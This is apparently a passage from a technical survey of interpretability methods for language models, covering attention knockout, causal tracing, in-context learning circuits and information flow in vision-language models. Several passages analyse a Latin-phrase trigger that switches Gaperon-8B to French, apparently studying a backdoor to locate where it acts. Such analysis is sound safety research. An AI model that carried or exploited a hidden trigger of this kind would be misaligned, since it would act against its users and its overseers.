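Wider windows also do more general damage. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025), a nine-layer window covered 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models and damaged them much more than the larger ones. With narrower windows, the small models behaved more like the others. The paper's plots label each window by its first layer, so a peak at layer 20 refers to layers 20 to 28. In a plot that labels windows by their middle layer, the same peak would refer to layers 16 to 24.

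### Relation words first, then the subject

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this drop peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect information about the relation before information about the subject. Word order alone doesn't explain this, because subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject came at the start of the sentence or later.

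The attention sink inflates these losses. Many prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject also blocks the sink at the first position. When Geva and colleagues left the first position readable, the largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the loss from blocking the other words in layers 5 to 20 fell from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks remained, so the evidence for two stages is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the peaks. The 40% may be slightly too low, since the first position sometimes holds part of the subject.

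They also checked which part of the subject mattered by blocking all of its tokens except one. In GPT-2 XL, the probability typically fell by 50 to 100% when the subject's last token was blocked, and usually stayed the same when it wasn't. In "Beats Music", the important token would be "Music", the only subject token that can attend to the whole name.

### What the last subject token has gathered

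To see what this token holds, Geva and colleagues converted its vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with the last position's vector after its final layer. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to almost 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was far higher than at the other positions they checked.

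For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For the Indonesian president Sukarno, they include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so the vector evidently holds loose associations as well as facts.

Most of these associations aren't present in the vectors the model looks up for the subject's tokens. The average of those vectors has an attributes rate of 4% in GPT-2 XL. Geva and colleagues set the contributions of ten consecutive sublayers at the last subject token to zero. Removing early MLPs lowered the attributes rate in layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%. So in this model, the early MLPs add most of the information about the subject.

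A collection of associations is not yet an answer, because "Beats Music" could call up "headphones" as easily as "Apple". Geva and colleagues therefore converted what each attention sublayer added to the last position into vocabulary scores. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, the answer was the top token in at least one layer. In the subject's own vector it ranked only about 1,000th on average in these cases, so the attention heads were doing more than copying the strongest association. Knockouts made this extraction less common:

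| What the last position could not read | Queries in which attention extracted the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% |
| Everything except itself and the last subject token | 44.4% |
| Itself | 39.4% |
| The last subject token | 37.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% |
| Everything except the first position | 0% |

Attention still extracted the answer in 44.4% of queries with only two readable positions, but also in 30.2% with the subject blocked. When the subject was blocked, relay tokens may have supplied the information, or the relation alone may have made the answer likely.

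Relay tokens also make the relation stage harder to interpret. The word "owned" comes after "Beats Music" and can attend to it, so blocking "owned" might also remove information about the subject. A further test suggests that this loss of subject information isn't the main effect. Geva and colleagues gave later attention sublayers vectors from early layers. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50% when done at the subject, and had a weaker effect at the other words. Those words apparently hold most of what they contribute very early, before the MLPs have added much to the subject.

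From these results, Geva and colleagues put together an account in three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add associated information to the vector at the subject's last token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's last token.

### What the knockout left open

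The knockout supports only part of this account. It shows that direct reads from the subject and the other words matter, and roughly in which layers, but not what information the model reads there. The knockout could cause the same 60% loss whether "Music" supplied the finished answer or a description of the company from which later layers worked out the answer. The claim that attention extracts the attribute depends on the vocabulary scores, which Geva and colleagues describe as an approximation, especially in early layers.

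The knockout also couldn't show which heads were responsible, because it blocked every head in the window. A separate analysis checked the heads' learned matrices for mappings from a subject token to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". It found a head with such a mapping for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads.

Blocking a connection also does not show where the model stores a fact. The link between "iPod" and "Apple" could be in the MLPs that process "iPod", in the attention heads that read it, or in both. The experiments that removed MLPs point to the early layers, while the analysis of heads points mostly to the upper ones.

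The role of the early MLPs may also be particular to some models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, early MLPs at the last subject token were important for recalling facts. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, early attention sublayers contributed more. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen, so the main comparison is less varied than the four names suggest. In Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but corrupting them made little difference. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the corruption test, and say that setting the outputs to zero confirmed the role of attention.

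### Causal tracing

A year before attention knockout, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had approached recall from the other direction. They asked which internal states contain enough information to bring a lost answer back. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of causal patching and compares three runs:

1. The model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save its internal states.
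2. They add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer "Seattle".
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved state, at one position and in one layer.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the last subject token's vector in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At this token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last position of the prompt, attention mattered more.

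Causal tracing locates the vectors that hold information, whereas the knockout tracks how it moves between tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", tracing could show that the vector at "Music" already supports the answer in a middle layer, even if that information doesn't reach "by" until a later layer. The two sets of results fit together well. Meng and colleagues had themselves proposed that MLPs gather information at the subject and that attention in high layers copies it to the last token.

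Tracing results depend on how the researcher damages the prompt. Kulumba and colleagues studied a Latin phrase that makes a model switch to French, and replaced it with either random noise or common English words. Restoring the last position in layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. They think the noise left later heads with unusable input, so even a correct state couldn't help. In later layers, the results of the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

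A state that restores an answer also isn't necessarily next to the weights that store the fact. Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose which MLP to modify to make the model give a different answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts in GPT-J. In layer 6, the usual layer to edit, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was therefore almost no help in deciding where to edit. It could still be right about where a fact is stored, because an edit may succeed by overriding the fact without changing it there.

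### The same test on newer models and on Mamba

Endy and colleagues repeated the knockout on Llama 3 and Mistral models. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject did the most damage in the later middle layers, as in GPT-2. Nearly all the models also depended on the first position.

Their main subject was Mamba, a family of language models that use recurrence instead of standard attention and so have no attention mask to change. The calculation can, however, take an equivalent form in which each position's output is a sum of contributions from that position and the ones before it. In Mamba-1, the factor that sets the contribution of position j to position i is

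Mᵢⱼ = Qᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · Kⱼ

Here Qᵢ depends on the token at i and Kⱼ on the token at j, much like a query and a key, and Hᵢⱼ describes how much of the information from j remains at i. Setting Mᵢⱼ to 0 blocks the connection. Because there is no softmax, this leaves the other factors unchanged, whereas an ordinary knockout changes the other weights.

On 672 facts that all the models completed correctly, blocking the subject in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the answer in GPT-2, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba. Other parts of the account did not hold for the Mamba models. They depended on the relation words only in later layers, while GPT-2 depended on them in very early layers. The Mamba models also did not depend strongly on the first position, and the softmax explanation of attention sinks would predict this lack of dependence.

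In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, stopping the last position from reading itself in late layers raised the probability of the answer. In Mamba-1, the probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this. They tested only facts the models could already recall, so the rise doesn't show that blocking this connection improves recall in general. It may be a side effect of putting the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

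### Masks that run to the last layer

Masking a sliding window of layers shows which layers matter, but not the layer after which the model no longer uses a token, because the model can still read the token in the layers after the window. A cumulative mask tests this by blocking attention to a position from a given layer through the last. If the answer stays the same, it doesn't depend on reading that position in those layers.

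Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, ran a similar test by replacing a token's vector instead of masking it. They prompted three 32-layer models, Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, for the capitals of countries. In "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the vector at "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the replacement came early in the network but still answered "Rome" if it came in the top third, so they had already taken the information for the answer from "Italy". The change to "Paris" also shows that the models took the country's identity from this vector.

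The layer after which earlier tokens stop mattering depends on the task. On questions about capitals, the models kept their normal accuracy when random vectors replaced all the previous tokens in roughly the top 30% of layers. On simple sums, Llemma-7B, a language model for mathematics, kept its normal accuracy only when the replacement was limited to the top 10%.

Cumulative masks can also show that large attention weights in late layers have no effect on accuracy. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, studied Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that processes video with sound. At layer 31, attention from the last position to the video rises sharply, and most of it goes to a few attention sinks among the image tokens. When the researchers stopped all text positions from reading the video and audio from layer 31 to the end, accuracy on four-option questions was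 42.5%, compared with 42.2% without the mask.

Kulumba and colleagues applied cumulative masks in both directions to Gaperon-8B, the 32-layer model with the Latin trigger. The nine-token trigger comes at the end of the prompt. Masking it from layer 0 onwards removed the switch to French, no matter how many more layers the mask covered. Masking it only in late layers had no effect, but the preference for French gradually weakened as they extended the late mask back towards layer 17.

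The mask that starts at layer 0 is less informative than it looks. Masking layer 0 alone removed the switch, so extending the mask to later layers couldn't reveal anything about those layers. Kulumba and colleagues also built the mask by setting the trigger's keys and values to zero, so the trigger's own tokens could no longer read each other properly. The model may therefore have failed to assemble the three Latin words. That would fit their finding that the trigger usually failed when all nine tokens were scrambled, but nearly always worked when the words were reordered, except when they were fully reversed.

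The late mask gives better evidence about when the model reads the trigger, though it doesn't entirely agree with the patching results. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the last position's vector in a damaged run, recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. They concluded that the model assembles the trigger at that position in layers 3 to 7. But a mask from layer 17 onwards still did harm, so some reading evidently continues after layer 7. Attention in layer 17 accounted for about 22% of the effect on average, but the share varied widely between prompts, and switching off that layer's attention output did not reduce the effect enough to explain the layer's role.

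## How worked examples in a prompt influence the answer

A model can often handle a new case after seeing a few solved ones in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. A model recalls a fact such as who owns Beats Music from its training, but with worked examples, much of the information is in the prompt, and attention has to carry it to the last position.

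Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, traced this route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their prompts contained one labelled example for each class, followed by a text to classify. This invented prompt uses their format for film reviews and counts every word as one token:

| Positions | Tokens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Review : A dull plot Sentiment : | first example |
| **8** | **Negative** | label word |
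| 9–15 | Review : A lovely film Sentiment : | second example |
| **16** | **Positive** | label word |
| 17–22 | Review : I laughed throughout Sentiment | text to classify |
| 23 | : | final position, which predicts the label |

They proposed that in early layers, the label words gather information from the examples before them. They also proposed that in late layers (their term for roughly the second half of the network), the final position reads this information from the label words and uses it to choose an answer. If so, the label words are relay tokens, like "car" in the "red car is" example.

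### Multiplying weights by gradients

Wang and colleagues arrived at these hypotheses by scoring every connection in every layer. They didn't use the raw attention weights, which can be large at a position that contributes almost nothing, such as an attention sink. Their saliency score for the connection from key position j to query position i in one layer is

I(i, j) = | Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) · ∂L/∂Aₕ(i, j) |

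Here Aₕ(i, j) is the attention weight in head h, and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The gradient ∂L/∂Aₕ(i, j) measures how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight fell to 0 and the others stayed the same. With invented numbers for one head at the final position:

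| Key position | Weight | Gradient | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "Review" | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.012 |
| 16, "Positive" | 0.10 | −1.50 | 0.150 |

The first token has six times the weight of "Positive" but less than a tenth of its saliency. Saliency is a reliable estimate only for small changes, because it assumes the loss changes linearly. The formula also sums the heads before taking the absolute value, so two heads with opposite effects can cancel out. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they took the absolute value first.

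They then averaged the scores over three groups of connections: from earlier tokens to the label words, from the label words to the final position, and all the rest. In the early layers of GPT-2 XL, connections into the label words scored high, while those from the label words to the final position scored low. In late layers, the connections from the label words to the final position scored highest. Both groups usually scored above the rest.

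### Cutting labels off from the examples

To test the first hypothesis, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention weights from each label word to all earlier tokens, in either the first five or the last five layers. In the prompt above, positions 8 and 16 could then attend only to themselves in those layers. As a control, they did the same to random non-label words. They used 1,000 test inputs for each of four datasets, which covered film reviews, types of question, news topics and emotions in dialogue.

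They measured the effect in two ways:

- Label loyalty is the share of inputs for which the model chooses the same label with and without the block.
- Word loyalty compares the five most likely next words in the two runs. It divides the number of words that appear in both lists by the number of different words in the two lists together. If the lists share four words, the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

Word loyalty can detect changes that label loyalty misses. For one news article, the model's five most likely words were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After early isolation, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The label stayed the same because "World" was still the most likely of the permitted labels, but word loyalty was 0 because the two lists had no words in common.

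Neither measure depends on the correct answer, which is useful here because the models did poorly on some of the tasks. GPT-2 XL's accuracy averaged 51.9% over the four datasets and was only 15.4% on the emotion data, below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. But high loyalty can mean that the model keeps making the same mistakes.

Isolating the label words in the first five layers changed the output substantially in both models. Isolating them in the last five layers made little difference, and so did isolating random words. Isolating the label words also cut them off from the attention sink at the first position, but the random words lost access to the sink too, so that loss alone probably doesn't explain the result.

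The result for the last five layers is weaker evidence. The hypothesis predicts it, because the label words would already hold the information they had gathered in their residual streams. But any change made so late has few layers left in which to affect the answer. However, Wang and colleagues found that isolating the label words in a larger number of late layers still had a negligible effect.

Labels such as "Positive" already have a meaning, so a model might classify a review correctly without learning anything from the examples. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on film reviews with the labels "A" and "B". GPT-2 XL and GPT-J did no better than chance, so the researchers used LLaMA-33B with eight examples per class, which reached 83.0% accuracy. Isolating the labels in the early layers again had the largest effect.

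### Attention from the final position to the labels

To test the second hypothesis, Wang and colleagues measured attention without blocking any of it. For each layer, they added up all heads' attention weights from the final position to each label word, then checked whether the model tended to answer with the label that received more attention. They quantified this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attention weight on a label is higher in a randomly chosen case where the model picked that label than in a randomly chosen case where it didn't.

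Suppose "Positive" received weights of 0.30 and 0.20 in two prompts where the model answered "Positive", and 0.25 and 0.10 in two where it didn't. Comparing each weight in the first group with each in the second gives four pairs. The first group's weight is higher in three of them (0.30 against 0.25, 0.30 against 0.10, and 0.20 against 0.10), so the AUC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC uses only the order of the weights, a weight of 0.30 doesn't have to mean a 30% probability of the answer.

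In late layers the AUC was close to 0.8. This is a correlation, and the influence could run the other way. The words "I laughed throughout" might already have made the vector at the final position lean towards "Positive", and heads might then attend to the matching label. Summing over the heads also combines those that raise a label's score with those that lower it.

Wang and colleagues changed these connections in a separate experiment. They multiplied the attention weights from the final position to the label words by factors trained on four extra examples per class. This raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, while putting the extra examples in the prompt instead lowered it to 46.9%. So attention to the labels can affect the answer. But the factors differed by label, head and layer, so some of the gain may come from correcting a general preference for certain labels. The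 experiment also doesn't show how much the unmodified model relies on that attention.

### Keeping only the label vectors

If the label words hold what the model needs from the examples, the rest of the example text should be unnecessary once the model has processed it. Wang and colleagues saved the vectors at the label words in every layer, then ran the model on the new text with these vectors in place of the full examples. The label vectors alone weren't enough, because the model then gave common words such as "the" a higher probability than any label. It also needed the vectors of formatting tokens such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

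| What the model received in place of the examples | Label loyalty, GPT-2 XL | Accuracy, GPT-2 XL | Label loyalty, GPT-J | Accuracy, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 100% | 51.9% | 100% | 56.8% |
| Formatting and labels as plain text | 51.1% | 38.8% | 53.5% | 40.8% |
| Vectors of formatting and random words | 49.0% | 40.0% | 49.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 57.5% | 41.7% | 71.1% | 52.3% |
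| Vectors of formatting and labels | 79.5% | 45.0% | 89.1% | 55.6% |

The label vectors did much better than the same labels as plain text, so they must contain more than the labels' meaning. They don't contain everything, since GPT-2 XL still changed its answer for about a fifth of the inputs. In GPT-J, one lucky choice of random words came within about 3 points of the accuracy with labels, so other positions also hold usable information.

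A heatmap of attention from the final position in a late layer would show little of this. In the film-review prompt, it might show high weights on "Negative" and "Positive" and almost none on "dull" or "lovely". Someone could conclude that the model ignored the example reviews, although they had already changed the vectors at the labels.

### Other routes in a newer model

Later experiments support the relay through the labels but also show that information can bypass it. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) blocked several groups of connections in Llama 3 8B, using six classification datasets and four examples per prompt. They give a larger role to the colon before each label. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the vector at this colon represented the example's text better than the vector at the label did. They propose that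 information passes from each example's text to this colon, then to the label, and then to the prompt's final colon.

Accuracy was 68.55% with no connections blocked. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after blocking each connection in either the lower half of the layers or all of them. The control blocked the same number of random connections.

| Blocked connection | Lower half | All layers | Control, all layers |
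|---|---|---|---|
| Colon reading its example's text | −15.82 | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Label reading the colon before it | −3.45 | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Final colon reading the labels | −10.03 | −10.22 | −0.06 |
| Final colon reading the new text | −21.10 | −28.38 | −0.55 |

Removing all the examples lowered accuracy by 17.90 points. Stopping the final colon from attending to the labels lowered it by 10.22 points, so about 43% of the benefit of the examples remained. If the labels were the only route from the examples to the answer, the two drops should have been about the same.

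Some of it may have come through the earlier colons. At the colon before the fourth label, for example, the model has already processed three complete examples and can predict a label, and the final colon can attend to that prediction. Blocking attention between the colons lowered the score by 1.56 points, but information could still pass through the labels in that test. The final colon could also attend directly to the example texts. The words of the new text come after the labels, so they could attend to the labels and pass the information on.

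Blocking attention from the labels to the colons lowered performance by only 3.42 points, perhaps because a label can also attend directly to the words of its example, as Wang and colleagues had proposed.

The loss of 30.60 points is harder to interpret because it left the model with 37.95% accuracy, below the 50.65% it reached with no examples. Missing information can't fully explain why the model did worse than it did without examples. The block may have made the labels look unrelated to their texts, or produced vectors that later layers couldn't use.

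The layers that matter also differ from the original account. Blocking the final colon's access to the labels in the lower half of Llama 3 8B caused nearly all the damage, even though the colon could still attend to them in the upper half. A cumulative mask would show the layer at which the model no longer depends on the examples. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this design for translation prompts, masking the instructions and examples together.

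### What a label's key and value contain

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) examined what information the label positions hold in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). They mostly used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning could not help the model. They mainly used causal patching between two prompts that differed in one place, and measured the margin, which for one-token labels is the right label's logit minus the wrong label's. When the margin falls by 1, the odds in favour of the right label are divided by about 2.7.

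In prompts with six examples, replacing one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class while keeping its label lowered the margin by 2.87. Inserting only the changed keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 lowered it by 2.35. Swapping the labels instead had its effect mainly through the values. In Qwen3-4B, the values at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 86% of that effect.

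The text of an example mainly affects how much attention its label receives, and the label determines what the head copies. A high weight on "bar" would mean the sentence before "bar" belongs to the same class as the new text. The heatmap reflects the example text only through the brightness of its label.

The labels also receive this information in later layers than the blocking tests on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J would suggest. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the sentence's class into the label's vector. Wang and colleagues found that blocking had the strongest effect in the first five layers. The models and methods differ, and blocking in early layers may also have removed more basic information that later layers build on.

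Twenty heads that read the labels in Qwen3-4B carried about 60% of the effect of changing an example's class. The corresponding heads carried all of the effect in SmolLM3-3B and about half in Llama-3.2-3B. Disabling all twenty heads in Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74, but disabling any one of them lowered it by at most 0.09. An experiment that disables one head at a time could therefore miss almost all of their combined effect.

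The number of examples changes where these heads attend. With invented labels, the models chose the right label about 20% of the time when given one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. When no label appeared twice, one of the strongest reading heads in Qwen3-4B put 0.91 of its attention on the first token. Wang and colleagues used one example per class in their main experiments, but their labels were ordinary words, and they found similar results with two examples per class.

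When the labels are ordinary words, their meaning gives the model another basis for its answer. When Gao and Gao used labels such as "animal" and "food", roughly half the margin came from the examples and half from the meaning of the labels. With such labels, a model could answer many questions correctly even if a mask blocked its attention to every example.

### Examples that read each other

While blocking a route tests whether the model needs it, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether the route is enough on its own. They gave Gemma-2 models pairs such as a country and its capital, where the second item takes the place of the label. They left intact the connections from each input to its output, from the outputs to the final position, and from the new input to the final position. On every other connection between different parts of the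 prompt, they replaced the keys and values with ones from a prompt of random words.

In Gemma-2 2B, this reduced network kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, capital cities and capitalisation. Restoring connections between examples, from one input to the next or from one output to later ones, brought accuracy with ten examples back to at least 90% of the full model's on every task.

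The separators within and between the examples, such as the tab between a country and its capital, were hardly needed in these tasks. This seems to conflict with the importance of the colon in Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different prompt formats, and Bakalova and colleagues suggest that the difference in method could also explain part of the discrepancy. Their random prompts had the same separators as the real ones, so the model could still recognise the format, whereas blocking a connection removes information about both the format and the example.

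The final position also didn't favour examples that resembled the new input. Replacing the keys or queries with those from another prompt for the same task had almost no effect on accuracy. This may depend on the task, because every country-capital pair illustrates the same rule, while a classifier with invented labels has to find the examples that match the new text.

The connections between examples matter most when some examples are ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues asked a model for the past tense of verbs, and seven of the ten examples used verbs such as "put", whose present and past forms are the same. These examples also fit the simpler task of copying the word. The full model reached 95% accuracy, but the network without connections between examples reached 56%, and most of its errors came from copying the verb.

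The researchers then replaced the keys and values that the final position read from the three unambiguous examples with those from a prompt in which every example was unambiguous. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the replacements came from a clearer prompt. The same replacement at the ambiguous examples had little effect. The keys and values at the unambiguous examples apparently carried information from the other examples that copying was a competing interpretation, and the model needed that information at the final position to rule copying out.

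## Questions about images: direct reads, relays and backup routes

When a model answers a question about an image, most of the information it needs is in the prompt. The final position can read this information directly from the image's tokens, or indirectly from the question's tokens after attention has copied it there. Knockout studies have reached opposite conclusions about which route models use. Research from July 2026 suggests that this is partly because of the knockouts themselves, since a model can use one route when the other is blocked.

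### How an image enters the sequence

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, processes an image. Software crops the image to a square and cuts it into 576 patches in a 24 by 24 grid. An image encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small adapter network converts the vectors to the size the language model uses. These vectors then occupy 576 positions in the same sequence as the question and pass through the same layers. In newer models an image can take up far more positions. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,305 image tokens and only 65 text tokens per prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B.

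The image encoder is itself a transformer, without a causal mask, so the patches exchange information before the language model processes them. Hiding an object by masking its patches therefore requires knowing how far information about it has spread. Neo and colleagues tested this by replacing some patch vectors with an average image vector and asking LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image. They counted how often the model stopped mentioning a small object it had named before the replacement.

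| Replaced patches | Average number | Descriptions that lost the object |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own patches | 12.6 | 33% |
| The same, plus adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% |
| Patches with the highest gradient-based scores | 40 | 49% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2% |

Most of the information evidently stays near the object, but a mask that covers only the object's own patches leaves much of it readable.

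The causal mask determines which routes exist, depending on whether the image or the question comes first:

| Route | Image, then question | Question, then image |
|---|---|---|
| Image → final position | possible | possible |
| Image → question → final position | possible | impossible |
| Question → final position | possible | possible |
| Question → image → final position | impossible | possible |

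When the image comes before the question, the vectors at the image's positions are the same whatever the user asks. This is true even with two-way attention between patches, which Gemma 3 uses, because the patches still can't attend to a question that comes after them.

### Moving the question in front of the image

Abhinandan and colleagues found that putting the question before the image usually lowers accuracy, even though the model can then process the image with the question in view. Their main benchmark, NaturalBench, contains 1,900 groups of two images and two questions, and a group counts as correct only if the model gets all four image-question pairs right. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.351 with the question last and 0.270 with the question first, although the prompts contained the same tokens. Random guessing on four yes/no questions would score 0.0625.

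Three other models also did worse with the question first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 0.277 to 0.102, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything and scored 0. Gemma-3-27B showed no significant difference. It was the largest model in the comparison and the only one with two-way attention between patches, so either property could explain the result.

Putting a question before an image changes the vectors at the image's positions. Abhinandan and colleagues asked two different questions about one photograph of a living room and compared these vectors between the two runs. With the question first, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point in the same direction) fell to 0.825 by the last layer. But when they compared each run with one on the image alone, the changes caused by the two questions were 92 to 96% the same. Most of the change apparently came from having any question there,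 so this is weak evidence that the question directs processing towards the relevant parts of the image.

They also measured how much attention the final position gave to each part of the prompt. The table shows the highest value in any layer.

| | Question last | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question | 0.148 | 0.068 |
| Attention to the image | 0.094 | 0.237 |

These values are averages over 150 yes/no questions that the model answered correctly when the question came last and incorrectly when it came first. The difference may be smaller for questions where the order didn't change the answer.

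### Blocking what the final position reads

To test whether these weights mattered, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the final position's attention to the question or the image in all 36 layers. They used 250 yes/no questions, each paired with an image, and chose them without regard to the model's answers. As a control, they blocked its attention to a random span of text. The table shows the change in accuracy, with 95% intervals for the two statistically significant effects.

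| What the final position could not read | Question last (accuracy 0.588) | Question first (accuracy 0.576) |
|---|---|---|
| The question | −0.056 (−0.096 to −0.020) | +0.004 |
| The image | 0.000 | −0.096 (−0.152 to −0.040) |
| Random text | −0.008 | +0.004 |

In both orders, blocking lowered accuracy only for the part of the prompt that had received more attention. The attention weights and the knockout results are therefore consistent about which part matters, but not about how much. With the question last, for example, the image's peak weight was 0.094, but blocking the image had no effect on accuracy.

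The agreement is also not entirely independent evidence, because blocking a part of the prompt that gets more attention raises the remaining weights more. If the peak values held for a single head, blocking the image would raise that head's other weights by 31% with the question first and by 10% with the question last. The random text span doesn't control for this, because it was only as long as a question, while the image filled about 2,300 positions.

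Accuracy was low in both orders even with nothing blocked. Guessing between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, and LLaVA-1.5 got 0.503 of the individual items in the full benchmark right by always answering "Yes". Of 250 items, the model got 147 right (0.588) with the question last and 144 (0.576) with the question first, compared with an expected 125 from guessing. The loss of 0.056 is 14 answers, almost two-thirds of the model's margin over guessing with the question last. With the question first, blocking the image left 120 correct answers, slightly fewer than expected from guessing.

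The sample also barely shows the effect the knockout was meant to explain, since the two orders differ by only three answers. On the full benchmark, the model got 0.792 of individual items right with the question last and 0.753 with the question first. Abhinandan and colleagues don't explain why accuracy was so much lower in the knockout sample.

In a broader test with the question first, they blocked every position after the question from attending to the image, and accuracy fell by 0.204. Starting from 0.576, this would leave about 0.37, well below guessing, so the block must have pushed the model towards wrong answers or replies other than "Yes" or "No".

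Abhinandan and colleagues point out that their main knockout removes only the direct read, so tokens between the question and the final position can still act as relays. They say this is why accuracy fell only partway when they blocked the question. The loss of 0.056 measures what the direct read adds beyond what these relays carry, not how much the model depends on the question.

The same caveat applies even more strongly to the effect of +0.004 with the question first. In that order, all the image's tokens come after the question and can act as relays for it, so the final position may also pick up information about the question when it reads the image. The knockout therefore doesn't show that the model answered without using the question.

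The route table suggests another explanation for the lower accuracy. When the question comes first, its tokens can't read the image, so they can't combine the question with the image for the final position. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the problem to the question's distance from the answer. Repeating the question after the image restored accuracy to 0.350, while a short cue in the same place brought it only to 0.292 and padding tokens didn't help. But a repeated question is closer to the answer and can also read the image, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. Tests with images of different sizes give some support to the distance explanation. The gap between the two orders grew from 0.05 with 64 image tokens to 0.08 with 324, then levelled off.

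### Two studies that disagreed

Earlier knockout studies, which put the image first, disagreed about whether the final position reads the image directly. Neo and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on 100 photographs with questions such as "What is on the bed?". They started the model's reply with "It is a", so the next token had to name the object. When they blocked the final position from reading the object's patches and the adjacent ones, the model kept 82% of its performance with the block in layers 15 to 24, and 67% with it in all layers. Blocking the same patches in the earliest layers had no effect. They concluded that the model extracts information about the object directly from the image, in the middle to late layers.

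They also tested whether the last row of image tokens acts as a relay, since previous work had suggested that it might hold a summary of the image. Preventing that row from reading the rest of the image changed nothing, so the model didn't need such a summary. However, they didn't test the question's tokens as relays, and the model kept two-thirds of its performance when the final position couldn't read the object in any layer.

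Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion with four LLaVA models, including the one Neo and colleagues used. They tested six types of question, with an average of about 920 examples each, using only examples the model answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer.

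In LLaVA-1.5 13B, blocking the final position's access to the image had little effect for five of the six question types. Blocking its access to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking the question tokens' access to the image had the largest effect, lowering the probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers. There was a smaller drop around layer 10, averaging about 21% for four of the types.

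Zhang and colleagues blocked different patches separately. The early drop came mostly from patches outside the objects in the question, and the later drop came mostly from patches showing those objects. They concluded that the question's tokens first collect general information about the image, then details of the relevant objects, and that the final position reads the question's tokens after that.

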